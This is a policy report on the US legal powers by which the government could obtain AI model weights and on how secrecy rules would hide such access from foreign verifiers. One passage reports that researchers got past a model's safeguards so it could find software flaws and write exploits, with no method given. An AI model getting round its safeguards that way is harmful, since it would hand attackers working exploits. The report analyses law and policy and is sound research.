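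An agency might try to get around this by targeting one of the lab's foreign employees. Suppose an American lab has a British researcher in London who can open the weights from her work account. She is a foreigner abroad, so she could in principle be a target, and collection from her account might include the lab's files. But Section 702 forbids targeting someone abroad when the purpose is to target a particular, known person in the United States. Since the lab counts as a person under the law, this should prevent the agency from using the researcher to get the weights. The agency would also need a foreign intelligence reason to target her.

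The duty to give "assistance" doesn't help the agency much to get model weights either. A company must provide what the government needs to collect a target's communications. A lab can produce a user's chats without handing over the model, so the government would have to explain why it needed the model too.

These arguments rest on the published text. The FISA court hears most cases in secret and only from the government, and it has accepted surprising readings of FISA before. From 2006 it let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' phone calls under a section that allowed the FBI to demand things "relevant" to an investigation. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the section had never authorised it. The FISA court's newer opinions can also be slow to appear. Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration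 Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that in September 2026 the administration was almost two weeks past a legal deadline for declassifying one of them.

Still, using Section 702 to obtain an American lab's weights would require a more strained reading of the law than the phone-records programme did. The court stretched the word "relevant" to allow that programme, but here it would have to ignore an explicit ban. An administration that wanted the weights would have better options, including a contract or perhaps the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry.

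Section 702 applies more readily to foreigners' chats than to model weights. If an official in Berlin asks an American chatbot to summarise a negotiating paper, she is a foreigner abroad, the lab probably counts as a provider, and the paper is clearly about a foreign government. A directive could require the lab to hand over her prompts, the answers and the files she uploaded. Nothing public shows that a lab has received such a directive, but one would be a routine use of the law.

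An agency collecting a target's chats could also obtain the weight changes from a customised model. Some labs let customers train a model further on their own data, and often store the changes as a small separate file attached to the customer's account. If the customer is a foreign company, an agency could argue that this file is the target's data, like an uploaded document. The file would be nearly useless without the original model, which belongs to the lab.

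### National security letters

A senior FBI official can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. The official only has to certify that the records are relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying, and that any investigation of an American isn't based solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. Section 2709 of title 18 of the U.S. Code authorizes these letters to communication companies, and other laws authorize similar letters to banks and credit agencies.

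Section 2709 lets the FBI request a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for calls, along with the equivalent for electronic services. The FBI has at times wanted more, but in 2008 the Justice Department's lawyers told it that it could request nothing else under the section. The FBI could therefore use a national security letter to learn who holds an account at an AI lab, since when, and some billing information. It couldn't lawfully use one to demand the user's prompts, let alone the model's weights.

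A foreign verifier would learn nothing about a lab's weights from knowing that the lab had received a hundred national security letters. The letters get so much attention mainly because they usually come with a nondisclosure order, a legal ban on telling anyone about them.

### FISA's older powers

FISA also lets the government seek an order against a single target. For electronic surveillance, the government must show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the account or place under surveillance. An American lab would meet the first condition only if it were secretly working for another state. The Attorney General can authorise some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, but only of channels used exclusively by foreign powers, or of property that they openly and exclusively control.

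Orders for physical searches come closer to reaching weights. FISA defines a physical search as an intrusion meant to lead to the "seizure, reproduction, inspection, or alteration" of information, material or property, which includes copying a drive. The government must again show that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target owns, uses or possesses the property. In the most realistic case, a foreign spy works at a lab and has stolen weights on a laptop. If the FBI had an order to search the laptop, agents could copy the weights.

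China's Counter-Espionage Law provides a similar legal route, but the American one is narrower on paper. A judge must approve the search, the order covers a particular target's property, and the agents must follow rules limiting what they keep and share about Americans, including American companies. Those rules would make it hard to justify passing the model to another agency to run, but an outsider couldn't check whether the FBI had followed them.

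FISA's power over business records used to be the best fit for obtaining model weights. From 2001 to 2020, Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA court to order anyone to produce "any tangible things" relevant to certain national security investigations. The phone-records programme relied on this section. A hard drive is a tangible thing, and the court had treated electronic records as tangible too, so weights could plausibly have qualified if they were relevant to such an investigation.

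Congress let that wording lapse in March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun or that concerned earlier events. The law went back to an older version that covers only transport companies, hotels and similar places, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The FBI must also give reasons to believe that the records concern a foreign power or its agent. A lawyer might argue that a data centre is a storage facility, but Congress had rented lock-ups in mind when it wrote those words in 1998. The change shows how quickly a legal finding about weights could go out of date. If Congress revived the 2001 wording, the government could reach an American lab's weights much more easily, even if nothing at the lab had changed.

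### A foreign lab on an American cloud

Section 702 threatens model weights more when the lab is foreign. Suppose a French lab stores an unreleased model, unencrypted, with an American cloud company. The argument that US agencies could lawfully use Section 702 to copy the model has several steps, and the early ones are the best supported.

The cloud company is a provider because it sells storage and processing to the public. The lab is a possible target because FISA's definition of a person includes companies, and the lab is neither American nor in the United States. The government doesn't have to show that the lab works for the French state, though it would for an individual FISA order. These steps follow fairly directly from the statute's text.

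Whether the weights count as foreign intelligence information is less certain. They would have to be information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American security or foreign affairs. An agency could argue that the best unreleased model in France reveals what France will soon be able to do in cyber operations or weapons research. That argument is stronger if the lab supplies the French armed forces and weak if it makes menu-translation software. The collection must also fall under a certification the court has approved. Officials have publicly described certifications on foreign governments and related entities, terrorism and weapons proliferation. A private lab with no government customers doesn't obviously fit any of them, though the full list may be secret.

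The claim that Section 702 covers a stored file of this kind is also an inference. Public accounts of the programme describe emails, calls and messages, but the authorisation is for acquiring "foreign intelligence information", which needn't be a message. Federal wiretap law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include a transfer of data, so the lab's upload of the weights may count as one. An analyst would still need to identify the lab's storage account in a form that the court's targeting rules allow, and those rules are only partly public.

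President Biden's executive order of October 2022 allowed American intelligence agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its allies, not to give American companies a competitive advantage. The order would forbid copying the French model to help OpenAI, but not copying it to find out whether it can design a cyberattack. An agency that had the file could do much more with it than run that test.

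No public evidence shows that the agencies have used Section 702 to collect anyone's weights. But a French lab's weights on an American cloud have weaker legal protection from the US government than an American lab's weights in the same building. A Chinese lab renting space there would probably have even less, since American agencies already treat leading Chinese AI companies as a security concern. If Section 702 ends in March 2027, the agencies would need probable cause that the French lab was a foreign power or the agent of one, which they would probably not have for an ordinary private company.

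The lab can partly protect its weights by encrypting them and keeping the keys itself, so that the cloud company has only an unreadable file to hand over while the weights are in storage. But to run the model on the cloud company's chips, the lab has to decrypt the weights there, and protection then depends on how well the hardware keeps them from the company that owns it.

### The CLOUD Act and Microsoft's answer

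European discussions of American cloud companies often confuse Section 702 with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to produce customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Congress passed the act while the Supreme Court was considering a dispute over an FBI warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft had argued that American warrants didn't apply there, and the act settled the question.

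The act didn't give American officials new grounds to demand data. They still need a warrant, court order or subpoena under existing law, usually in a criminal investigation. To get the contents of a customer's files, they generally need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause that the files contain evidence of a crime. An agency that only wanted to know how good the French model was couldn't show that. Prosecutors who suspected the lab of stealing an American company's model might well be able to, and their warrant would still cover the weights if they were moved to the cloud company's data centre in Paris.

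A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand that would make it break another country's law. The act's special procedure for this is available only when that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the act, as Britain and Australia do, and the customer is a foreigner living abroad. Otherwise, providers have to rely on more general legal principles.

The CLOUD Act also has no exemption for Americans. Many American labs rent computers from cloud companies, so their weights are customer data. A judge could therefore issue a warrant for the weights if they were evidence of a crime, even though Section 702 would not allow intelligence agencies to target the lab. The warrant would be poorly suited to supplying an intelligence agency with a model, because it would give prosecutors a copy for a particular case, under a judge's supervision.

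On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The rapporteur asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data, entrusted to it by French public bodies, to the American government without the French authorities' explicit agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He also said that Microsoft examines each demand and resists unfounded ones, but has to comply with valid ones.

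His answer concerned citizens' data and American demands in general, so it doesn't settle whether Section 702 covers model weights. But it is good evidence that a French subsidiary and a French data centre don't put a customer's files beyond American law, because Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to say that they did. The French senators couldn't check his statement that no such transfer had happened. Section 702 directives require secrecy, and the American parent company could have received one without telling its staff in Paris.

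## Which other powers and contracts give the US government access to weights?

The US government has ways to get an American lab's weights besides surveillance law. It could try the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies supply what national defence requires, although no president is known to have used it to obtain a model. The government can also buy access, and every publicly known delivery of unreleased weights happened by agreement.

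### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has extended it many times. The current extension runs out in December 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). The administration has reason to want another extension, because President Trump invoked the Act in June to boost munitions production (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*).

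The powers to compel are in Title I of the Defense Production Act. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how they might apply to AI. Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota who used to advise the Justice Department on national security law.

Officials routinely use priority orders, which make a company fill the government's order before anyone else's. An AI lab that received one would have to prioritize the government's service access, answering its requests first when the lab's computers were busy. The order would do little to give the government custody of the weights, because copying a file takes minutes and doesn't involve waiting behind other customers. It also couldn't speed up delivery of the weights if the lab had never agreed to deliver them.

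Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, if he finds the company capable of doing the work. And he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. These two powers might cover the weights themselves, because the Act defines materials to include products and the technical information that goes with them, and a file of weights could arguably be either.

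The government has little experience of using the Act this way. It rationed copper and aluminium during the Korean War, and redirected vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The original Act also let the president requisition property, which would have been the obvious way to take a copy of a model, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

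Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president gather information. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used this power to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. The companies also had to report who owned and possessed the weights of their most powerful models, and how they protected those weights. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

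The companies had to describe their weights but didn't have to hand them over. An official might argue that weights are themselves information. Title VII also allows inspections of a company's property, but for the purpose of administering the Act, which wouldn't naturally include keeping a copy of a model and using it. The reports would have contained much of what a foreign verifier wants to know, but they went only to the US government.

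### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background, most of which neither side disputes. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude Gov for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

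In autumn 2025, during discussions about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not foreseen how AI would change surveillance when they wrote existing law.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second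 that it is essential. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

The government chose the designation. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He said he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute let him impose that wider ban.

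Negotiations continued anyway. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led them for the Pentagon, wrote a memo on 2 March that called Anthropic "hostile" and justified the designation. Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute in that case covers covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms.

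The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend that designation and ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-to-one majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

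On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

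The litigation also produced some of the best public evidence on who controls a model that the military uses. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't, and the government did not rebut it. The company provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After deployment, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the Pentagon's prompts. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test and approve before use. The two restrictions at the centre of the dispute were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

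So the dispute was over the developer's permission to use the model for anything lawful, rather than possession of the model. The Pentagon was already using it, and the developer could not switch it off.

The dispute also shows that an American lab can openly defy its government and win at least one of the resulting cases. But Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stood. Another lab might decide that two contract clauses were not worth risking that much revenue.

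### What the Act might have forced Anthropic to do

The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether it could. Rozenshtein, who published his analysis the day after the ultimatum, thinks the answer depends on what the government demands, particularly whether the company already makes it.

Some government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe the Act can force a company to accept a contract for a product it doesn't ordinarily supply. Baker objects that Congress should have said so clearly if it had wanted this. The Supreme Court has also grown sceptical when the executive finds vast powers in vague wording, and it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. The Act's regulations also normally allow a company to reject a priority order for "an item not supplied", unless the Commerce Department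 directs otherwise.

Rozenshtein considers two demands the government might have made. The first is for the same Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions. The government could argue that the weights and abilities would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. The Act lets the president allocate services on conditions of his choosing. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it offers no one an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein considers the question open, but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, another analyst of the Act whom he quotes, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk".

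The government might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safety behaviour. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, so the government's case would be weaker. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could reply that its training choices are speech, which the First Amendment protects from government compulsion. Courts have not settled whether training choices are protected in this way.

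The same test gives different results for different labs when the government demands weights. A lab that sells only chatbots and programming interfaces could fairly say that a copy of its weights is an item it doesn't supply. A lab that has already delivered a model to a government site or a defence contractor would find this harder to argue, because the government could say it was ordering another copy of an existing product. Each voluntary delivery may therefore make it easier for the government to defend compelling another. The lab's best reply would probably be that it had licensed one model for particular work, and that its newest unreleased model is a different item.

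A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the Act can be fined up to $10,000, and those responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year. Rozenshtein, following Bullock, expects that a lab would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary order, which can arrive within days. This would work reasonably well for service access, because the lab could close the account if it won, but badly for weights, because an agency could copy them within days. As with a Chinese lab's complaint against an intelligence officer, winning later would not ensure that every copy was deleted.

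Constitutional protection of property might not help much either. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property and that the government must pay for them if it takes them for public use. A lab that proved its weights had been a trade secret might therefore receive compensation while the government kept its copy.

Rozenshtein's last point, that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed a company's behaviour, may matter most in practice. Anthropic held out, but other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

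### The June directive on foreign users

Four months after the ultimatum, the Commerce Department used a different power on Anthropic. In a letter of 12 June 2026, it imposed the licence requirement for foreign users that led the company to switch off its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for everybody. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

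An American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models could find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos, and on 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models.

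The department cited its authority over emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers the directive unprecedented. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

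According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government did not publish the letter when it took effect, so the public first learned of it from Anthropic. Anthropic could hardly have kept it secret, since it had to explain to customers around the world why two products were no longer available. Handing over a copy of the weights would not have interrupted any products, so customers would not have needed an explanation.

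The directive controlled who could use the models, and it is not evidence that the government took the weights. Reviewers can look for gaps in a model's safeguards by sending it prompts, without having its weights. The directive took effect only because Anthropic switched off a service it ran itself. This doesn't prove that no agency had a copy, because a copy on a government computer would have kept running throughout the 18 days.

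This power might also hinder a foreign verifier. If the department sent such a letter again, an American lab could need a licence before letting foreign inspectors examine the model, even if the inspection took place in California.

### Who holds the weights when a lab cooperates

Labs give the government voluntary access in several ways, and the weights end up in different places.

Officials test some models before the public can use them. The Commerce Department's AI testing body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for early access to new models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a further voluntary process for labs to work with the government on releases. That same month, according to Mayer Brown, another developer showed the government what its next models could do. At the government's request, it then released them first to a small group of partners whose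 names it had shared with officials.

This kind of preview needs only service access. The lab can give testers an account, and can switch off the model's outer safeguards for them, while the weights stay on the lab's servers. No public evidence shows a lab handing over weights for a test, so the lab most likely keeps them. But companies and officials often describe access too loosely for outsiders to be sure. Anthropic "extended access" to Mythos to government partners in spring 2026, and press reports from April said the National Security Agency was "deploying" it. Either phrase could describe an account on Anthropic's service or a copy on the agency's own network.

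Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so a lab can't serve a model to them from its ordinary data centres and has to move a copy of the weights onto them. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that agencies "at the highest level" of national security had already deployed the models, and that only people working in classified environments could use them. Government customers had used earlier Claude models through Amazon's cloud service, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

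The best evidence on control is a finding by the US District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic cannot view prompts to Claude, change the model or shut it down on Pentagon systems. A lab that runs a model as a service can do all of these things, so the Pentagon is not using Claude as a service run by Anthropic. A company may still hold the weights, however. Anthropic delivers the model either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and if a contractor such as Amazon hosts it, the contractor holds the weights and officials use them as a service. The court did not need to decide whether an official could copy the files, and it did not address the question.

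A contractor in this position is a weaker barrier to government access than the lab. It didn't train the model and has less to lose if a copy spreads, and the government is often one of its largest customers. But an agency that wanted its own copy would still have to persuade the contractor to break its licence with the lab, or use a legal power to override that licence. A foreign verifier who inspected only Anthropic's offices would not see the contractor's machines or its dealings with the government.

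The clearest case is OpenAI's delivery of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory, because both parties agree that the model is on the government's own machine. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on the Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos announced a partnership to "install" the models on its own machine, and OpenAI has since confirmed that it deployed them there. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, called Venado "a government computing resource".

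The government also has hardware to run the weights, since Los Alamos National Laboratory lists 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips in Venado. The announcements show that unreleased weights from a leading American lab have gone to the US government, though not whether administrators can copy the files. A verifier could not establish such a transfer for any Chinese lab from comparable public documents. However, the model is old. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and has released much stronger models since, so the 2025 announcements are little help in determining whether the government holds the weights of OpenAI's best models today.

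### The most direct route and the most used

Title I of the Defense Production Act is the government's most direct legal means of compelling a lab to hand over its weights. Section 702 of FISA bars intelligence agencies from targeting an American lab, and export controls only restrict whom a lab may serve. Title I lets the president order a company to supply something, and its wording is broad enough for a government lawyer to argue that it covers weights. That argument is strongest against a lab that has supplied weights before, but it might not succeed, and the power lapses unless Congress renews the Act.

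The government mostly relies on contracts and other agreements. These put o3 on Venado and put Claude on classified networks. They also avoid every difficulty with the Act, because a lab that agrees to deliver its weights leaves no dispute for a court to decide. It has been harder to judge how freely a lab agrees since February 2026, when the Pentagon showed what it might do to a lab that refused its terms. Chinese labs' agreements raise the same doubt, because the labs need officials' goodwill for licences, travel and investment. An international agreement that banned only compelled access would still allow governments to obtain weights by agreement, the one route by which weights are publicly known to have reached the American government.

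## Would anyone outside the country learn of an access order?

Outsiders probably wouldn't learn of an access order unless somebody leaked it. An American lab that receives a secret national security demand is not allowed to disclose it, and the figures the lab is allowed to publish are too vague to reveal it. Chinese labs don't publish such figures. Outsiders have learned of secret orders to technology companies mostly from leaks, and sometimes because a company changed a product in a way its customers noticed. Customers wouldn't notice if a lab copied its weights for an agency.

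### Who has to keep quiet

The FBI can't lawfully use a national security letter to get model weights, but the secrecy rules for these letters are unusually detailed and give a good idea of what a foreign verifier would face. *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, the section of the U.S. Code that authorises the letters, lets the FBI forbid a company to disclose a request for records. A senior official must first certify that disclosure may endanger national security or somebody's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The FBI could easily use the diplomatic ground against a foreign verifier, since news of a secret demand to an AI lab could well upset the other parties to an agreement.

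The ban binds the company's officers, employees and agents. They may tell a lawyer, the people whose help they need to comply, and anyone else the FBI approves, all of whom must also keep the secret. The chief executive might not be told, as at a Chinese lab.

The statute sets no end date for the ban. Under procedures adopted in 2015, the FBI reviews a ban three years after the full investigation began and again when it closes. A company can also contest the ban earlier under another section of the U.S. Code, *Judicial review of requests for information*. Once the company gives notice, the government has 30 days to ask a federal court to confirm the ban, which stays in force in the meantime. The judge must confirm it if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. The judge can consider evidence that the company never sees, and must close the hearing and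 seal the papers as far as needed to maintain secrecy. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and went to court. He couldn't publicly identify himself as the recipient until 2010, and a judge didn't lift the rest of the ban until 2015.

A company that receives a Section 702 directive must help in a way that protects the secrecy of the collection, and must store any records it keeps about it under security procedures that the government approves. The company can challenge the directive in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and then in a special appeals court. The government classifies the surveillance court's orders and often publishes censored versions several months later, according to the Congressional Research Service. The companies' duties have survived Section 702's expiry, so they still can't talk about directives that remain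 in force.

For model weights, classified contracts probably matter more than either kind of gag. The US government has obtained models mainly by agreement, and officials can classify such agreements. Staff then need official clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement to see them. Information normally stays classified for ten years, but officials can extend that to 25 (*Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*, 9th Cir. 2023). A lab that signs a classified contract has accepted the secrecy, so it has little reason to challenge it in court. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory chose to announce the delivery of o3. If they had kept it quiet, a foreign government might still not know about it.

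### What "0 to 249" can hide

Until 2014, the US government classified even the number of national security demands a company had received. It relaxed this rule after Edward Snowden's leaks, and Congress wrote the new system into law in 2015. *Public reporting by persons subject to orders*, the relevant section of the U.S. Code, lets companies choose among four reporting formats, all of which give the number of demands only as a range.

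| Width of each band | Lowest band | What the company counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0–999 | National security letters and FISA orders separately, with some detail on the type of order | Half a year; FISA figures at least 180 days old |
| 500 | 0–499 | National security letters and FISA orders separately, with less detail | Half a year; FISA figures at least 180 days old |
| 250 | 0–249 | All demands together | The previous half-year |
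| 100 | 0–99 | All demands together | One year, ending at least a year before publication |

OpenAI reported receiving 0 to 249 national security demands in the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the same half-year gives national security figures only for 2024, because the company reports in the narrowest band and so must wait a year to publish them. Anthropic received 0 to 99 demands in 2024, targeting 0 to 99 accounts.

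Anthropic and OpenAI both give exact numbers for ordinary requests, such as police search warrants. Anthropic received two demands for the content of users' chats in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests in the first half of 2026.

Because the lowest range in every reporting format starts at zero, OpenAI would have published the same national security figure whether it had received no demands, one or 249, and a single demand would be enough to obtain a model.

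If a company reports a band, that is weak evidence that it has received at least one demand, too weak for a verifier to rely on. The law offers the bands to companies that are already under a secrecy requirement, so a company that has never received a demand should be free to say so. But a cautious company might use a band from the beginning to avoid having to change its wording when a demand arrives. The band would also reveal nothing about what the government had asked for.

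The bands also cover only national security letters and demands under FISA, so they would not show access to weights obtained through a Defense Production Act order or a contract. In the two formats with the widest bands, a company must wait 540 days before it includes its first FISA demand concerning a new product.

The law does let the government and a company agree to publish more than this. The US government could use that provision to let each leading lab state publicly that it had received no demand for weights. Other states would then be relying on statements from companies that the same government can order to keep quiet, so the statements would be only slightly better evidence than a band.

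### Why exact numbers stay secret

Twitter tried to publish more without the government's agreement. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report with the exact number of demands Twitter had received in the second half of 2013. It also wanted to say "zero" wherever that was true. In September the FBI replied that the details were classified, but it was willing to let Twitter say that surveillance affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users.

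Twitter sued in October 2014, arguing that the censorship violated its freedom of speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the government in March 2023. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech, and found that the government had met it. They accepted that exact numbers could show foreign adversaries which services the United States was watching and which it wasn't, and so help them move to a safer one. That reasoning applies as much to a true "zero" as to a large number.

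The judges relied mainly on classified evidence. One of Twitter's lawyers had passed a background check so that he could read it, but the government refused to show it to him, saying he had no "need to know". EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Twitter, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". The Supreme Court declined to hear Twitter's appeal in January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*.

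The court's reasoning applies less well to weights than to surveillance. A spy who learns that the FBI is watching Twitter can use something else, but a foreign state that learns of a government copy of a model has no equivalent way to evade it. A lab that sued to disclose such a copy would therefore have a somewhat better case than Twitter had. The government could answer that the copy was a military secret, and judges usually defer to it on such questions. The case would take years whoever won, and a foreign verifier would be among the people the court was keeping the secret from.

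### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to get round these bans with a warrant canary, a regularly updated statement that they have received no secret order. If an order arrives, the company removes the statement or stops updating it, so readers can infer that it has received one.

The legal theory behind warrant canaries is that a government may order a company to stay silent but may not order it to lie. No American court has published a decision on whether that theory is correct. A prosecutor could argue that removing a canary reveals exactly what the ban forbids the company to disclose. *Twitter v. Garland* supports that argument, because the court let the government stop Twitter from truthfully reporting "zero" orders. In 2015 Australia banned some canaries by making it a crime to disclose that a warrant for a journalist's communications records does or doesn't exist.

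Canaries have also been hard to interpret. In November 2013 Apple stated that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the business-records power. The statement was missing from later reports, but the government had meanwhile issued new rules on what companies could publish, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Apple had received an order or was following the new rules. Riseup, a small email provider popular with activists, let its canary lapse in late 2016, and its users feared mass surveillance. The following February, Riseup explained that it had received two sealed warrants in ordinary criminal investigations of online extortion.

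A canary about weights would have further problems. It can give only one warning, so a lab that removed it over a minor request could not use it to signal a later demand for its best model. The person who updates it may not know about a demand made to an engineer. A lab that had willingly given the government its weights would not want to warn anyone.

### Yahoo's secret case

Yahoo went further than a canary and refused to comply. In 2007 the US government ordered it to help collect foreigners' communications under a temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo told the surveillance court that collection without individual warrants was unreasonable and violated the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The court rejected this argument, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data*. *Yahoo faced huge fines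 for ignoring government data demands* (Feeney, 2014) reported that the government then threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day. Yahoo gave in and lost its appeal in August 2008.

Other technology companies heard about the case before the public did. With the court's permission, the government showed them documents from the case to persuade them to comply too, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. In January 2009 the appeals court published a censored version of its ruling that left out Yahoo's name. For more than four years after that, outsiders could know that a company had fought the government and lost, but not which company it was.

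Yahoo asked the court to unseal the records after Snowden's leaks in 2013 (The Next Web, 2014). Yahoo published about 1,500 pages in September 2014, though the government still withheld some documents. Yahoo's top lawyer, Ron Bell, wrote that the company "had to fight every step of the way".

So the public got most of the story after seven years, and only because of a leak and a company that wanted to talk. After a delay that long, a copied AI model would hardly matter any more. If a verifier learned today of a copy made in 2019, the model would be roughly as capable as GPT-2.

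### Britain's notice to Apple

Outsiders learned much sooner about a secret British order to Apple. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had given Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. In this case, that meant giving access to data customers store on iCloud. Companies are not allowed to reveal that they have received such a notice, according to Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that is challenging the system in court.

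Apple couldn't discuss the notice, but outsiders could see a change in its service. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* recounts that soon after the leak, Apple stopped offering a feature called Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain while keeping it everywhere else. The feature keeps encryption keys on customers' own devices so that Apple can't read their files. Anyone who had read the Post's report could guess that Apple made the change because of the notice.

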